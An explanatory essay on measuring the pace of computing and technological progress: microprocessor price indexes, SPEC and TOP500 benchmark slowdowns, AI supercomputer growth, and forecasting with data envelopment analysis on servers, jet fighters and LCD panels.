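Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), two of whom had worked on the 2006 study, used Intel's price lists in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* and reached the opposite conclusion. By their preferred index, quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, while the official index fell by only 6% a year. According to Flamm, their index also fell by 42% a year in 2000–04 and 46% in 2004–09, so its rate of decline was nearly constant from 2000 to 2013.

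They argue that a change in Intel's pricing distorted the official index. Intel used to cut a chip's price steeply as it aged, but by 2011–12 most list prices stayed flat. The official index used the matched-model method. Postrel's *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute* explains that this method treats each new product as a separate item, so the index misses any extra quality the product offers at the same price. For example, if a $300 chip stays at $300 when a better $300 chip arrives, the index shows no price decline.

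Byrne and colleagues used list prices only from the first year after each chip's launch because they thought later list prices were misleading. They reasoned that Intel was either giving growing, unpublished discounts on older chips or selling fewer of them because they had become poor value. They measured each chip's quality by its average score on a standard benchmark suite.

### How benchmark scores affect the result

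A regression on benchmark scores can turn a modest gain in performance into a large fall in quality-adjusted price. Suppose new chips score 20% higher than last year's but cost the same. If price rises in proportion to the score across Intel's range, the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 17%, since 1/1.2 = 0.83. But the fastest chips usually carry a premium. If a chip that is 10% faster costs 33% more, price rises with the cube of the score, and the same improvement lowers the quality-adjusted price by 42%, since 1/1.2³ = 0.58.

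The larger figure is right if buyers pay that premium for speed alone. Flamm objects that faster chips also tend to have other features that buyers value or that cost money to make, such as built-in graphics or lower power use. If those features improve more slowly than the scores, a regression that leaves them out exaggerates the fall in price. He calls the constant rate "most likely an artifact of omitted variables".

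The best evidence for this comes from Sawyer and So. Flamm reports that they reproduced the fast fall after 2009 using benchmark scores and first-year prices. When they added chip features to the regression, the estimated fall became much smaller, and statistical tests rejected the model without those features. They used first-year prices in both regressions, so the choice of prices cannot explain the difference.

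Flamm also simulated a market of ten million invented chips whose prices fell by $10 at constant quality. A regression with the right features recovered the $10, but a regression on speed alone estimated a fall of $75. It valued each unit of speed at $4.13, an average over all the features that make a chip faster. Speed rose by 500 units over time, but entirely through higher clock rates, which added only $4.00 per unit to the price. The regression therefore overvalued each unit by 13 cents, which produced the $65 error. This proves that the bias can occur, but not that it is large. The average chip in the simulation costs about $8,600, so the error is less than 1% of the price, and a different mix of features could reverse its direction.

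To look for hidden discounts, Flamm compared list prices with online retail prices for 163 Intel processors from 2000 to 2010. If discounts on older chips had grown after 2006, retail prices should have started to fall further below list prices as chips aged. He found no significant change. However, large computer makers negotiate prices that outsiders can't observe, and his retail data end just before the years when the two indexes disagree most.

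### How large was the slowdown?

Flamm's index probably errs in the other direction, because his regression allows each chip design its own price level. When Intel introduces a new design that does more work at the same price, the regression can attribute the gain to the design instead of counting it as a fall in price. The index then misses part of the improvement, much as a matched-model index does. This would explain why his two indexes are so close in 2010–14, at 3.5% and 2.3% a year.

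A cruder calculation, which avoids both regressions, assumes that Intel's desktop processors sold at constant prices. The rise in benchmark scores that Flamm measured would then have cut the price of performance by 37% to 39% a year in 1995–2000 and 15% to 20% a year in 2005–16, depending on the type of task. The calculation ignores the benefit of extra cores, and Intel was trying to raise its average selling price after 2010. Still, it suggests a real slowdown, though smaller than in Flamm's index.

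Computer prices also fit poorly with a constant fall of more than 40% in processor prices. Newswise's *New Study Suggests That Rapid Innovation in Semiconductors Provides Hope* quotes Byrne and colleagues asking why computer prices had not fallen faster if processor prices had. They suspected that the official computer price index also had measurement problems.

The US statistics bureau stopped publishing the official microprocessor index in 2015, apparently for confidentiality reasons, so we cannot use it to answer the question for later years. For AI chips, Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of the growth in performance per dollar is equivalent to a price fall of 33% a year, close to the rate for microprocessors in 1988–94. But that estimate also reflects Nvidia's margins and gains from chip design, so, like Intel's prices, it does not directly measure manufacturing progress.

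## Have processor and supercomputer benchmarks kept their pace?

Chip prices reflect profit margins as well as technology. Benchmarks avoid this problem by measuring how fast a machine finishes a fixed task. Two of the longest records come from SPEC CPU, a processor benchmark suite dating from 1989, and the TOP500, which has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers since 1993. Performance growth has slowed in both, but about ten years apart.

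### How SPEC scores a processor

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a non-profit organisation whose members include chip makers, computer makers and universities. Most of its test programs come from real applications, such as a Python interpreter or a model of regional ocean currents. A machine's score on each program is a reference machine's running time divided by its own. In SPEC's example for its newest suite, a program that plays Othello took 37,556 seconds on the reference machine and 2,956 seconds on another machine, which therefore scored 12.7.

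The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios, which is the nth root of the product of n ratios. With this average, the choice of reference machine doesn't affect how two machines compare. Suppose machine A is 2 and 8 times as fast as the reference machine on two programs, and machine B is 4 times as fast on both. Both have a geometric mean of 4. If the reference machine took twice as long on the second program, the ratios would be 2 and 16 for A and 4 and 8 for B, and both means would rise to 5.7. An ordinary average would put A 25% ahead with the first reference machine and 50% ahead with the second.

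A single unusual program can still distort the score. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), the opening chapter of John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook on computer architecture, mentions libquantum, a program in the 2006 suite with scores orders of magnitude above the rest. In a suite of 13 programs, a hundredfold gain on one of them raises the overall score by 43%. The score also depends on the compiler, which translates the programs into machine instructions, so a score can rise without any change to the chip.

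### Splicing old and new suites

SPEC released new suites in 1992, 1995, 2000, 2006, 2017 and 2026. Old benchmark programs finish too quickly as machines improve. If speed grows by 52% a year, a program that takes ten minutes will take nine seconds a decade later, and small delays unrelated to the processor will make up a larger share of the measured time. Computers also change in other ways. According to SPEC (2026), the newest suite has 52 benchmarks, up from 43, its speed tests use up to 64 GB of memory, up from 16 GB, and more of its integer tests can use many processor cores at once.

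There is no formula for converting scores from the 2017 suite to the 2026 suite. Analysts instead look for machines with scores on both suites and use the ratio of the two scores as a scaling factor. The result depends on which machines they choose, as this invented example shows:

| Machine | Year | Score on old suite | Score on new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2010 | 100 | not tested |
| B | 2016 | 200 | 10 |
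| C | 2016 | 210 | 8.4 |
| D | 2022 | not tested | 20 |

Machine B gives a scaling factor of 20, which puts machine D at 400 on the old scale and growth since 2010 at 12.2% a year. Machine C, which might have too little memory for the new programs, gives a factor of 25. That puts machine D at 500 and growth at 14.4% a year.

A wrong scaling factor makes performance appear to jump or drop when the benchmark suite changes. The 25% difference between these factors changes the growth rate by about two percentage points over twelve years, but would change it by about six over four years. Analysts can avoid this error by comparing only machines tested on the same suite, or by running the new suite on old machines, though many older desktop computers cannot hold the 64 GB of memory it needs.

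SPEC's rules should produce some machines with scores on both its 2017 and 2026 benchmarks. Since August 2026, anyone submitting 2017 results to its website has also had to submit 2026 results, and in November SPEC will stop accepting 2017 results. But these paired scores will all come from a few months of submissions, and in SPEC's early tests the two sets of scores were far from perfectly correlated.

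### Five growth rates since 1978

The best-known spliced record, in Hennessy and Patterson's textbook, shows processor speed on SPEC's integer programs relative to the VAX 11/780 of 1978. The newest edition of the chapter, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), extends the record to about 2022 and revises two of the growth rates.

| Period | Yearly growth, 2019 edition | Yearly growth, 2026 edition | Doubling time, 2026 edition |
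|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–86 | 22% | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–11 | 23% | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–15 | Just under 12% | Just under 12% | About 6 years |
| Since 2015 | 3.5% | 9% | 8 years |

Over the whole record, performance rose about 90,000-fold, or roughly 30% a year, a rate that does not match any of the five periods.

The textbook does not test whether these changes are larger than chance would produce, but its chart has one score per year from 1986 to 2011, which is enough for a Chow test. The 17 yearly changes in the log score up to 2003 average 0.417, and the eight after 2003 average 0.208. The F statistic is about 13, so the slowdown after 2003 is significant at the 5% level, even after allowing for a search over 18 possible dates.

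The largest yearly gain after 2003 was 67% in 2006, the year SPEC replaced its benchmark suite. If an error in splicing the old and new scores inflated that gain, the true slowdown was sharper than it appears.

A forecast of 52% annual growth in processor performance from 2003 would have been 5.4 times too high by 2011 and more than 100 times too high by the early 2020s.

The revision for the years since 2015 is a reason to be cautious about growth rates estimated from recent data. The textbook's 2019 figure of 3.5% a year rested on only a few years of scores and left out the 2017 suite, which had too few results. The 2026 edition has more years of data, but it also needed another splice and includes chips with more cores, and either change could have affected the rate. Over seven years, growth of 9% a year instead of 3.5% makes performance 44% higher.

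### Why clock rates stopped rising

Processor speed depends on how many clock cycles a chip completes per second and how much work it does in each cycle. According to the 2019 edition, clock rates rose by almost 40% a year from 1986 to 2003. Total performance grew by 52% a year, so work per cycle grew by about 9% a year. From 2003 to 2011, performance growth slowed to 23% a year, entirely because clock rates grew by less than 2% a year. Work per cycle must have grown faster than before, by at least 20% a year, partly through the use of several cores.

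Clock rates had been able to rise because smaller transistors used less power. In 1974, the engineer Robert Dennard observed that a given area of chip would use the same power even as it held more and smaller transistors. The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to

C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. If its dimensions and voltage shrink by 30%, its capacitance also falls by 30%, and it can switch 43% more often. Its power falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or 49% of what it was. Its area also falls to 49%, so power per unit of area stays the same.

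Dennard scaling ended around 2004 because designers could no longer lower voltages and currents while keeping circuits dependable. If the voltage in the example stays constant, each transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, so the chip produces twice as much heat per unit of area. To prevent that, designers would have to run the chip at a clock rate 30% below the old one or leave about half of the transistors idle. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) also attributes the stall in clock rates mainly to power, which had reached a level where further increases made little economic sense.

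### One core or many

In 2004, Intel cancelled its fastest single-core designs and turned to chips with several cores. Extra cores speed up a program only if its work can be divided among them. Amdahl's law gives the gain as

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

where s is the share of the work that has to run on a single core and N is the number of cores. If s is 10%, eight cores run the program 4.7 times as fast as one core, 16 cores 6.4 times and 32 cores 7.8 times. No number of cores can exceed a factor of ten. If the number of cores doubled every two years, the program's speed would grow by 17% a year from 8 to 16 cores, 10% a year from 16 to 32 and 6% a year from 32 to 64. A constant rate of progress in cores therefore produces a falling rate of progress in speed.

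SPEC publishes a separate rate score for people who need to run many jobs at once. The tester runs several copies of each program and multiplies the usual ratio by the number of copies. In SPEC's example, a machine ran four copies in a little under half the time the reference machine took for one, which gave a score of 8.65. Doubling the number of cores on a chip without making each core faster can double its rate score, but a program that uses only one core runs no faster.

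The chips in the textbook's chart had two cores in the mid-2000s and mostly eight by the early 2020s. The extra cores alone could have increased the number of jobs a chip could finish by about 10% a year. A server that handles thousands of separate requests benefits from all of that growth, so the textbook's growth rates for recent years are probably too low for such uses.

The chart's figures may overstate the performance of a single core. Since 2007, the fastest machines in the chart have used compilers that automatically divide some of the work among cores. Estimates that try to isolate one core vary widely. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) quotes Bill Dally of Nvidia, who had predicted growth of 19% a year but found that it was closer to 5%, and mentions an AMD chart in which single-core performance had recently started to fall. The article considers both estimates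 a little low. Flamm's benchmark figures for Intel desktop chips are also well above both, at 17% a year from 2005 to 2016.

Single-core speed will be even harder to track with SPEC's speed score in the 2026 suite, because more of the suite's integer programs use several cores. The suite's rate score is a better source if the tester runs only one copy of each program, because each copy runs on a single thread.

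### Supercomputers slowed down ten years later

The TOP500 ranks supercomputers twice a year by their speed on Linpack, which solves a large system of linear equations. The equations form a dense matrix, a table of numbers in which no entry is zero. Jack Dongarra, who helped create the test, told Data Center Knowledge, an industry news site, that Linpack was a good way to measure computers in 1979 but is less suitable now, because large scientific problems mostly involve matrices with many zeros.

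Dongarra also helped create a newer test, HPCG, for such problems. Supercomputers typically reach about 72% of their theoretical peak speed on Linpack but only 2.3% on HPCG. This difference matters a lot to a scientist choosing a machine, but it doesn't affect the growth rate as long as both percentages stay the same from year to year.

Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's editors, told Data Center Knowledge around 2020 that performance had grown by about 80% a year until 2013 and by about 40% a year since. At those rates, the doubling time lengthened from about 14 months to about 25. He also gave a thousandfold increase from 2002 to 2013, or 87% a year. A forecast that assumed 80% growth from 2013 would be twelve times too high after ten years if growth continued at 40%.

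Supercomputers kept their pace for ten years after single processors slowed down, because their builders could add more processors. Linpack divides well among many processors, so Amdahl's law limits it less than most programs. If each processor improved by about 23% a year after 2003, as on SPEC's tests, supercomputer growth of 87% a year would require roughly another 50% a year from larger machines and chips better suited to Linpack. Larger machines need more money and power, which cannot grow at that pace indefinitely.

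Spending on supercomputers slowed after 2013, and owners expected to keep their machines longer. Data Center Knowledge describes both as consequences of the slowdown in performance growth, but they could also have contributed to it. Buyers have less reason to replace a machine when the next one is only slightly better, and fewer replacements slow the performance growth of the whole list.

Longer lifetimes can explain only part of a lasting slowdown. If the average age of machines on the list rises by two years while performance grows 80% a year, the list's performance ends up lower by a factor of about 3.2 than it would have been, but growth returns to its old rate once the average age stops rising. By 2020, the gap between 80% and 40% annual growth had already reached a factor of 5.8 and was still widening. Slower budget growth lowers the list's growth rate for as long as it lasts. Strohmaier's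 figures don't separate these effects from slower progress in chips.

### AI supercomputers

Slower progress in general-purpose processors makes specialised chips more attractive. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) reports that processor performance per dollar grew by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but by less than 10% a year after 2008. If a specialised chip starts with a tenfold advantage and never improves, a general-purpose processor needs about six years to catch up at the earlier rate and at least 24 at the later one. The exact rates are questionable because they come from the official price data that Byrne and colleagues consider distorted, but the argument holds as long as the slowdown was large.

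AI chips are the main example. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems with chips suited to training large AI models. They estimated growth from the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started running, between 2019 and early 2025.

| Feature of the leading systems | Growth factor per year | 90% interval |
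|---|---|---|
| Peak performance in 16-bit arithmetic | 2.5 | 2.4–2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 | 1.5–1.8 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Hardware cost, adjusted for inflation | 1.9 | 1.8–2.1 |
| Power requirement | 2.0 | 1.6–2.2 |
| Performance per watt | 1.34 | 1.25–1.43 |

On a logarithmic scale, half of the growth in performance came from using more chips and half from using better ones. But the better chips cost more. Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and cost by a factor of 1.9, so performance per dollar grew by only about 32% a year. Higher spending therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth. If budgets had stayed constant and performance per dollar had improved at the same rate, performance would have doubled every two and a half years instead of every nine months.

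The growth rate also depends on the starting point. The fastest AI supercomputer at the beginning of 2019 was Summit, a US government machine that had entered service before the study period. By March 2025, the fastest was xAI's Colossus, with more than 50 times the performance, which implies growth by a factor of about 1.9 a year rather than 2.5. Pilz and colleagues found several systems from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend, but excluded them from the fit because data for those years were too sparse. They also note that those early machines were used for science rather than large AI training runs.

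The sample covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and governments disclose more about their systems than companies do. The leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year and the leading public ones by a factor of 1.9, so a trend that combines them depends partly on how many of each the sample contains.

Pilz and colleagues compare their result with an estimate that the fastest TOP500 machine improved by 45% a year from 1994 to 2023. That estimate is probably too low. It implies a 48,000-fold increase, while Strohmaier's two rates imply an increase of about two million-fold. His figures describe the whole list, but the top machine is unlikely to have fallen that far behind. AI supercomputers still improved faster than the TOP500 did at any time in Strohmaier's figures, though the two are measured differently. The TOP500 uses Linpack, which measures actual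 speed in 64-bit arithmetic, while the AI figures add up the chips' theoretical peak speeds in less precise 16-bit arithmetic.

Energy efficiency grew at nearly the same rate in the most efficient TOP500 machines (31% a year from 2013 to 2023) and the leading AI supercomputers (34% a year from 2019 to 2025). Nearly all of the AI systems' efficiency gain came from better chips, which fits Rahman's estimate that the most efficient AI chips improved by 40% a year. The AI systems' performance grew faster than that of the TOP500 machines mainly because their owners doubled the power supply every year.

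Performance per dollar has grown less steadily. Epoch AI estimates that it grew 49% a year across chips bought from 2023 to 2025, but the rate was only 6% until mid-2024. It then rose to roughly 100% as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which offered almost twice the performance per dollar of the previous one. The data cover twelve quarters and only one such switch, so they can't show whether 49% is a lasting rate or the average of a flat period and a one-time jump.

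Growth that depends on spending can end even if chips keep improving. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if the trends of 2019–2025 continue, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will have two million chips, cost about $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They expect power to be the main constraint, although companies could get around it by spreading a training run over several sites. The largest single system could then fall behind its trend while the computing power available for training an AI model continued to grow.

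## How is a rate of change measured when a product has several features?

The leading AI supercomputers improved much faster in speed than in speed per watt or per dollar. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on whether it accounts for the power and money needed for the extra speed.

Lim and Anderson (2016), in *Technology Trajectory Mapping Using Data Envelopment Analysis*, reviewed 40 studies that charted the progress of a technology, and most used a single measure, such as disk capacity. When products trade one feature for another, a single measure can show a false change in the rate of progress. Suppose three devices use the same amount of power. Device A (2018) scores 10 for speed and 10 for memory, device B (2021) scores 30 and 15, and device C (2022) scores 15 and 30.

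| Measure | Growth of the record, 2018–21 | 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 44% a year | None |
| Memory | 14% a year | 100% |
| Speed plus memory | 31% a year | None |
| Speed plus twice the memory | 26% a year | 25% |

The same three devices can show progress stopping, speeding up or staying constant, depending on which feature is measured. Adding the features together doesn't solve this problem, because the result depends on the weight given to each feature.

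Older methods fix the trade-off between features in advance. Lim and Anderson describe a method from 1973 that fits a flat surface by regression, so one unit of speed always trades for the same amount of memory. A later method assumes an ellipsoid, on which each further gain in speed requires giving up more memory than the last. Data envelopment analysis (DEA) instead derives the trade-off from the products on sale.

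### How DEA finds the frontier

Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes introduced data envelopment analysis (DEA) in 1978 to compare the efficiency of organisations. To apply DEA to products, the analyst first divides their features into inputs, which the buyer gives up (such as price or power), and outputs, which the buyer gets. DEA then compares each product with weighted mixes of the products available at the time. A product is behind the frontier if some mix needs no more of any input and delivers more of every output.

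A computer finds the best mix by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints. In the version that Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2006) used in *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982*, the programme for product k is

maximise φ, subject to

Σ λⱼ yᵣⱼ ≥ φ yᵣₖ for every output r

Σ λⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ xᵢₖ for every input i

Σ λⱼ = 1 and every λⱼ ≥ 0

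Here yᵣⱼ is the amount of output r that product j delivers, xᵢⱼ is the amount of input i that it needs, and λⱼ is its weight in the mix. The products with positive weights are k's peers. The score φ is the factor by which the best mix exceeds product k in all outputs at once. A product with a score of 1 is on the frontier.

### From the frontier to a forecast

Technology forecasting using DEA (TFDEA) turns the movement of this frontier into a yearly rate. Lee and Lee (2019), in *Technology Forecasting using Data Envelopment Analysis in Stata*, set out the procedure. For the three devices, with equal power use as the only input, it runs as follows:

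1. Solve the programme at each release date, using only the products released by then, and keep the products that were on the frontier when they came out. All three devices qualify.
2. Solve it again with every product released up to 2022. B and C are still on the frontier. A mix of half B and half C has 22.5 for both speed and memory, so A now has a score of 2.25.
3. Date the point on the frontier by the weighted release dates of the peers. This effective date is 0.5 × 2021 + 0.5 × 2022 = 2021.5.
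4. Convert the score into a yearly rate, γ = φ^(1/(effective date − release date)). For A, this is 2.25^(1/3.5) = 1.26, or growth of 26% a year.
5. Average the rates of all products that the frontier has passed. Here A is the only one.
6. Compare the target with the current frontier. A target of 45 for both features has a score of 0.5, so the frontier has to advance by a factor of two.
7. Forecast the date as effective date + ln(1/φ)/ln γ. This gives 2021.5 + 0.693/0.232 = 2024.5, or mid-2024.

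The first step excludes products that were already outdated at release, because their distance from the later frontier would reflect how far behind they started as well as later progress by other products.

The calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a manufacturer could have built the mix of B and C, a device with 22.5 for each feature. Without such a device, buyers in 2022 could improve on both features of A by a factor of only 1.5. An analyst who ran the calculation in 2021, before C existed, would have found the same factor of 1.5 and a rate of 14% a year. The measured rate then rises to 26% within a year because C fills a gap in the range.

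The rate also depends on the date assigned to the frontier. Some analysts date the whole frontier to the year of the analysis, as Lim, Runde and Anderson (2013) did in *Applying Technology Forecasting to New Product Development Target Setting of LCD Panels*. Doing so in the example would lower the rate to 22% a year and move the forecast from mid-2024 to mid-2025.

A regression averages over all products, but a DEA frontier is set by a few extreme ones, so one false specification can move it. If C's manufacturer claimed 40 for memory instead of 30, the measured rate would rise from 26% to 30%. Industry experts told Lim and colleagues that published contrast ratios for LCD panels can be unreliable because marketing departments exaggerate them.

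### Database servers and returns to scale

The first application used benchmarks for computer systems that process business transactions. *Assessing the Rate of Change in the Enterprise Database System Market* (Anderson, Hollingsworth and Inman, 2001) used scores from the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body, to derive a yearly rate for forecasting future record-setters. The later version, in *TFDEA* (Inman and Anderson, 2004), has one input, the total cost of the system, and one output, transactions per minute.

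The analyst also has to decide how size affects performance. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 allows variable returns to scale, so a small system is compared only with mixes of about its own cost. Without this requirement, the model assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that a system at half the price could deliver half the output. Applying the formulas above to the eight systems that Inman and Anderson list, with 2000 as the final year, gives different rates under the two assumptions.

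| System | Year | Total cost | Transactions per minute | Yearly rate, variable returns | Yearly rate, constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys Aquanta QR/6 | 1997 | $297,392 | 7,407 | 56% | Behind at release |
| ALR Revolution 6X6 | 1997 | $463,821 | 13,089 | 45% | 53% |
| Compaq ProLiant 3000 6/450 | 1998 | $176,042 | 6,290 | 66% | Behind at release |
| Unisys Aquanta QR/2V | 1998 | $424,297 | 19,118 | 39% | 49% |
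| Compaq ProLiant 3000-6/600 | 1999 | $160,643 | 8,050 | Still on frontier | 100% |
| Compaq ProLiant ML570 | 2000 | $201,717 | 20,207 | On frontier | On frontier |
| Dell PowerEdge 6450 | 2000 | $334,936 | 31,231 | On frontier | Behind at release |
| Unisys e-@ction | 2000 | $797,935 | 61,390 | On frontier | Behind at release |
| Average | | | | 51% | 67% |

At 51% a year, performance grows tenfold in 5.6 years, and at 67% in 4.5 years. With constant returns, only the system with the most transactions per dollar is on the frontier at any time, so the calculation is an ordinary price-performance trend. With variable returns, the 1999 Compaq stays on the frontier because nothing cheaper exists, although a buyer in 2000 could get two and a half times the performance for 26% more money. The largest Unisys machine costs four times as much as the Compaq ML570 but delivers only three times the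 output, so constant returns are not quite realistic here either.

The 100% figure comes from a single pair of systems dated one year apart. Because they are dated only by year, the real gap could be anything from a few days to almost two years, so the actual yearly rate could be higher or lower than 100%.

Inman and Anderson checked their forecasts on 1,265 cases. The output-oriented model predicted the range correctly in 43% of them and failed entirely in 21%. A second version, which apparently adds an input orientation that measures how far costs could fall at the same performance, was right in 63% of cases and never failed entirely. A wider range is more likely to be right, so this does not prove that the second version is more accurate. Inman and Anderson concluded that the method gives a good estimate of future trends but is "still prone to disruptive technologies".

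### Jet fighters: TFDEA against regression

Inman and colleagues also compared TFDEA with a regression on the same data. In 1993, the technology forecaster Joseph Martino published a regression that estimates when an American jet fighter first flew, based on its top speed, flying hours between failures, payload, and the range of its long-distance missiles. Inman and colleagues refitted this regression to the 19 fighters that first flew between 1944 and 1959, then used it to forecast when seven later fighters first flew. For TFDEA, they used the same four features as outputs and gave every aircraft an input of 1.

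The refitted regression is

year = 1937.4 + 6.89 × Mach number + 4.03 × hours between failures + 0.00269 × payload in pounds + 0.342 × missile range in miles

This formula adds a fixed number of years for each unit of a feature, so going from Mach 1 to Mach 2 takes as long as going from Mach 2 to Mach 3. TFDEA instead assumes constant percentage growth, and the published forecasts imply a rate of about 6.9% a year. The F-15, for example, was at 3.3 times the level of the 1959 frontier, measured from an effective date of 1956. At that rate, an improvement of this size takes 18 years.

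| Aircraft | First flight | TFDEA forecast | Regression forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-4E | 1967 | 1964.0 | 1959.3 |
| F-14 | 1971 | 1977.0 | 1962.6 |
| F-5E | 1971 | 1978.0 | 1976.3 |
| F-15 | 1972 | 1974.0 | 1967.6 |
| F-16 | 1974 | 1971.8 | 1967.8 |
| F-18 | 1978 | 1976.4 | 1971.8 |
| F-20 | 1982 | 1977.8 | 1975.1 |
| Average absolute error | | 3.7 years | 6.4 years |

The regression fitted the early fighters well, with an R² of 0.94 and a standard error of 3.2 years, but its errors for the later ones were about twice as large. Six of its seven forecasts were too early.

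Inman and colleagues report a p-value of 7% for the difference between the methods in their discussion of absolute errors, but 0.85% in their table. The table's t-statistic of 3.27 can be reproduced from the forecasts, and with seven aircraft it corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.85%. However, the test treats the seven comparisons as independent, even though every TFDEA forecast uses the same estimated rate. If that rate had been too high, all seven forecasts would have been too early.

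This regression is also easy to beat. In Inman and colleagues' scenario, an analyst in 1960 knows that the seven fighters will appear over the next 22 years. Guessing the midpoint, 1971, for all of them would have matched TFDEA's average error of 3.7 years. TFDEA's largest error was smaller, at 7 years compared with 11 for the midpoint. Its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, was also smaller, at 4.2 years compared with 5.3.

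The test also involved some hindsight. Inman and colleagues left out Martino's other method, in which experts assign weights to the features, because experts now know what happened after 1960. But Martino chose the four features in 1993, after all the fighters had flown. Both methods benefited from that choice, so the comparison is still fair, but a real forecaster in 1960 would probably have made larger errors with either.

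The TFDEA dates for the F-14 and the F-5E are also uncertain, because several mixes of older aircraft give the same score but have different effective dates. A mix dated three years later would move the forecast three years later too, so the analyst needs an additional rule for choosing among them.

### Which features to include

The F-5E flew about seven years earlier than TFDEA predicted. Martino's explanation, which Inman and colleagues accept, is that its designers had sacrificed range for gains in features the model included. Range was not one of the model's four features, so the prediction did not account for the loss.

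Adding features creates a different problem, because each new input or output is one more constraint on the mix and can only reduce φ or leave it unchanged. If device A were the lightest of the three and the analyst added lightness as an output, A would still be on the frontier in 2022 and the model would show no progress.

The results for LCD panels are consistent with this effect. Using two inputs (bezel width and weight per inch of screen) and three outputs (screen size, number of pixels and contrast ratio), Lim and colleagues found growth of 17% a year from 1997 to 2007. Lim and Anderson later used eight outputs for an extended set of panels. By that measure, the 2012 frontier was only 1.78 times ahead of a ViewSonic panel from 1998, which implies growth of about 4% a year. That rate is for one panel and a different period, but the extra outputs probably account for much of the difference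 between the two rates. Screens had become far larger and sharper, while viewing angle, one of the added outputs, has a natural limit.

Fighter aircraft show an even larger gap. Lee and Lee report yearly rates of 0.52% for American fighters first flown between 1944 and 1979 and 0.49% for Soviet ones from 1946 to 1987. Inman and colleagues' figures imply 6.9% for American fighters up to 1959. The periods differ, and the features may too. Lee and Lee put the F-22A and the F-35A at the same distance, 11% beyond the frontier of 1987. At 0.52% a year, that distance takes 20 years, so the forecast for both is 2007. The forecast is correct for the F-35A, but the F-22A first flew ten years earlier, in 1997. At 6.9% a year, the same distance takes less than two years, so a rate from one model is meaningless in another.

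Some features do not measure technology. In their application to mobile phones, Lee and Lee use price as the input and count the operating system's market share as an output, so a phone can move closer to the frontier just because its operating system becomes more popular. They report an annual rate of 2.1%, but their dates appear to be numbered in quarters, which would make the rate about 8.7% a year.

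DEA also scores each product using the weights that favour it most. A device with 31 for speed and 1 for memory would be on the 2022 frontier because nothing else is as fast, even if nobody would buy it. Lim and Anderson (2013), in *Incorporating Value Judgment in Technology Forecasting Using Data Envelopment Analysis*, therefore limit the weights and test this approach on LCD panels. An analyst could require, for instance, that memory count for at least a quarter as much as speed. Such limits bring back some of the judgement that DEA was meant to avoid, but a range of acceptable weights is easier to defend than one exact set.

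Anderson, Färe and colleagues (2002) argued in *Further Examination of Moore's Law with Data Envelopment Analysis* that the number of transistors covers only one aspect of a microprocessor's design. Their inputs included power consumption, which became more important soon afterwards, when heat stopped the rise in clock rates. Transistor counts alone would not have shown this change, and clock rates alone would have suggested that progress had nearly stopped. The paper also introduced the weighted effective date and dropped the assumption that every product is on the frontier at release.

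Durairajan, Prado and colleagues (2013), in *Forecasting Microprocessor Technology in the Multicore Era Using TFDEA*, updated this work with multicore chips. They combined Intel and AMD specifications, SPEC scores and a Stanford University collection of processor data. They consider their rate better for forecasting because it reflects recent designs. That depends on the recent pace continuing, and recent data are not always the better guide, as with computer prices in 1985.

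### Designs outside the existing range

With variable returns, the linear programme sometimes has no solution. For example, if a planned device uses 80 watts and all existing devices use 100, every weighted average of the existing devices also uses 100 watts. No mix meets the 80-watt limit, so the planned device gets no score and no forecast date. This problem can't occur in the fighter study, where every aircraft has the same input.

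Assuming constant returns would solve this, because a mix could then be scaled down. At 80 watts, the mix of B and C would deliver 18 for each feature. A target of 45 for each would be 2.5 times that, so the forecast date would be mid-2025, a year later than for a device that uses 100 watts. But the scaling has to make sense physically. Lim and colleagues rejected constant returns for LCD panels because doubling the bezel width and weight per inch does not produce a realistic panel with twice the size, pixels and contrast.

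*Technology Forecasting Using DEA in the Presence of Infeasibility* (Lim, 2018) instead modifies the programme so that it also gives a score for targets without a solution. When Lim reanalysed the LCD data, the new model made reasonable forecasts for targets that previously had none, and its other forecasts were consistent with the original ones. The targets without a solution are often the most unusual designs, so an analyst who leaves them out will test the method mainly on products that resemble existing ones.

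### When the frontier changes speed

TFDEA averages past rates and projects the average forward, so it assumes constant growth, as a simple trend line does. Durmuşoğlu and Dereli (2011), in *On the technology forecasting using data envelopment analysis (TFDEA)*, call this assumption the method's "fundamental handicap". They argue that it conflicts with the nature of technological change and may fail over long periods.

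The fighter data do not clearly show that the rate of progress changed. Dividing each later aircraft's distance from the 1959 frontier by the time it took gives rates between about 5% and 10% a year. The average is 7.2%, close to the 6.9% that Inman and colleagues projected. But the forecast errors follow a pattern. The F-14 and F-5E arrived in 1971, six to seven years before their forecast dates, while the F-16, F-18 and F-20 arrived two to four years after theirs. Progress may have slowed after 1971, or designers may have turned to qualities that the four features do not capture. Inman and colleagues note that a model for fighters after 1982 would probably need to include stealth.

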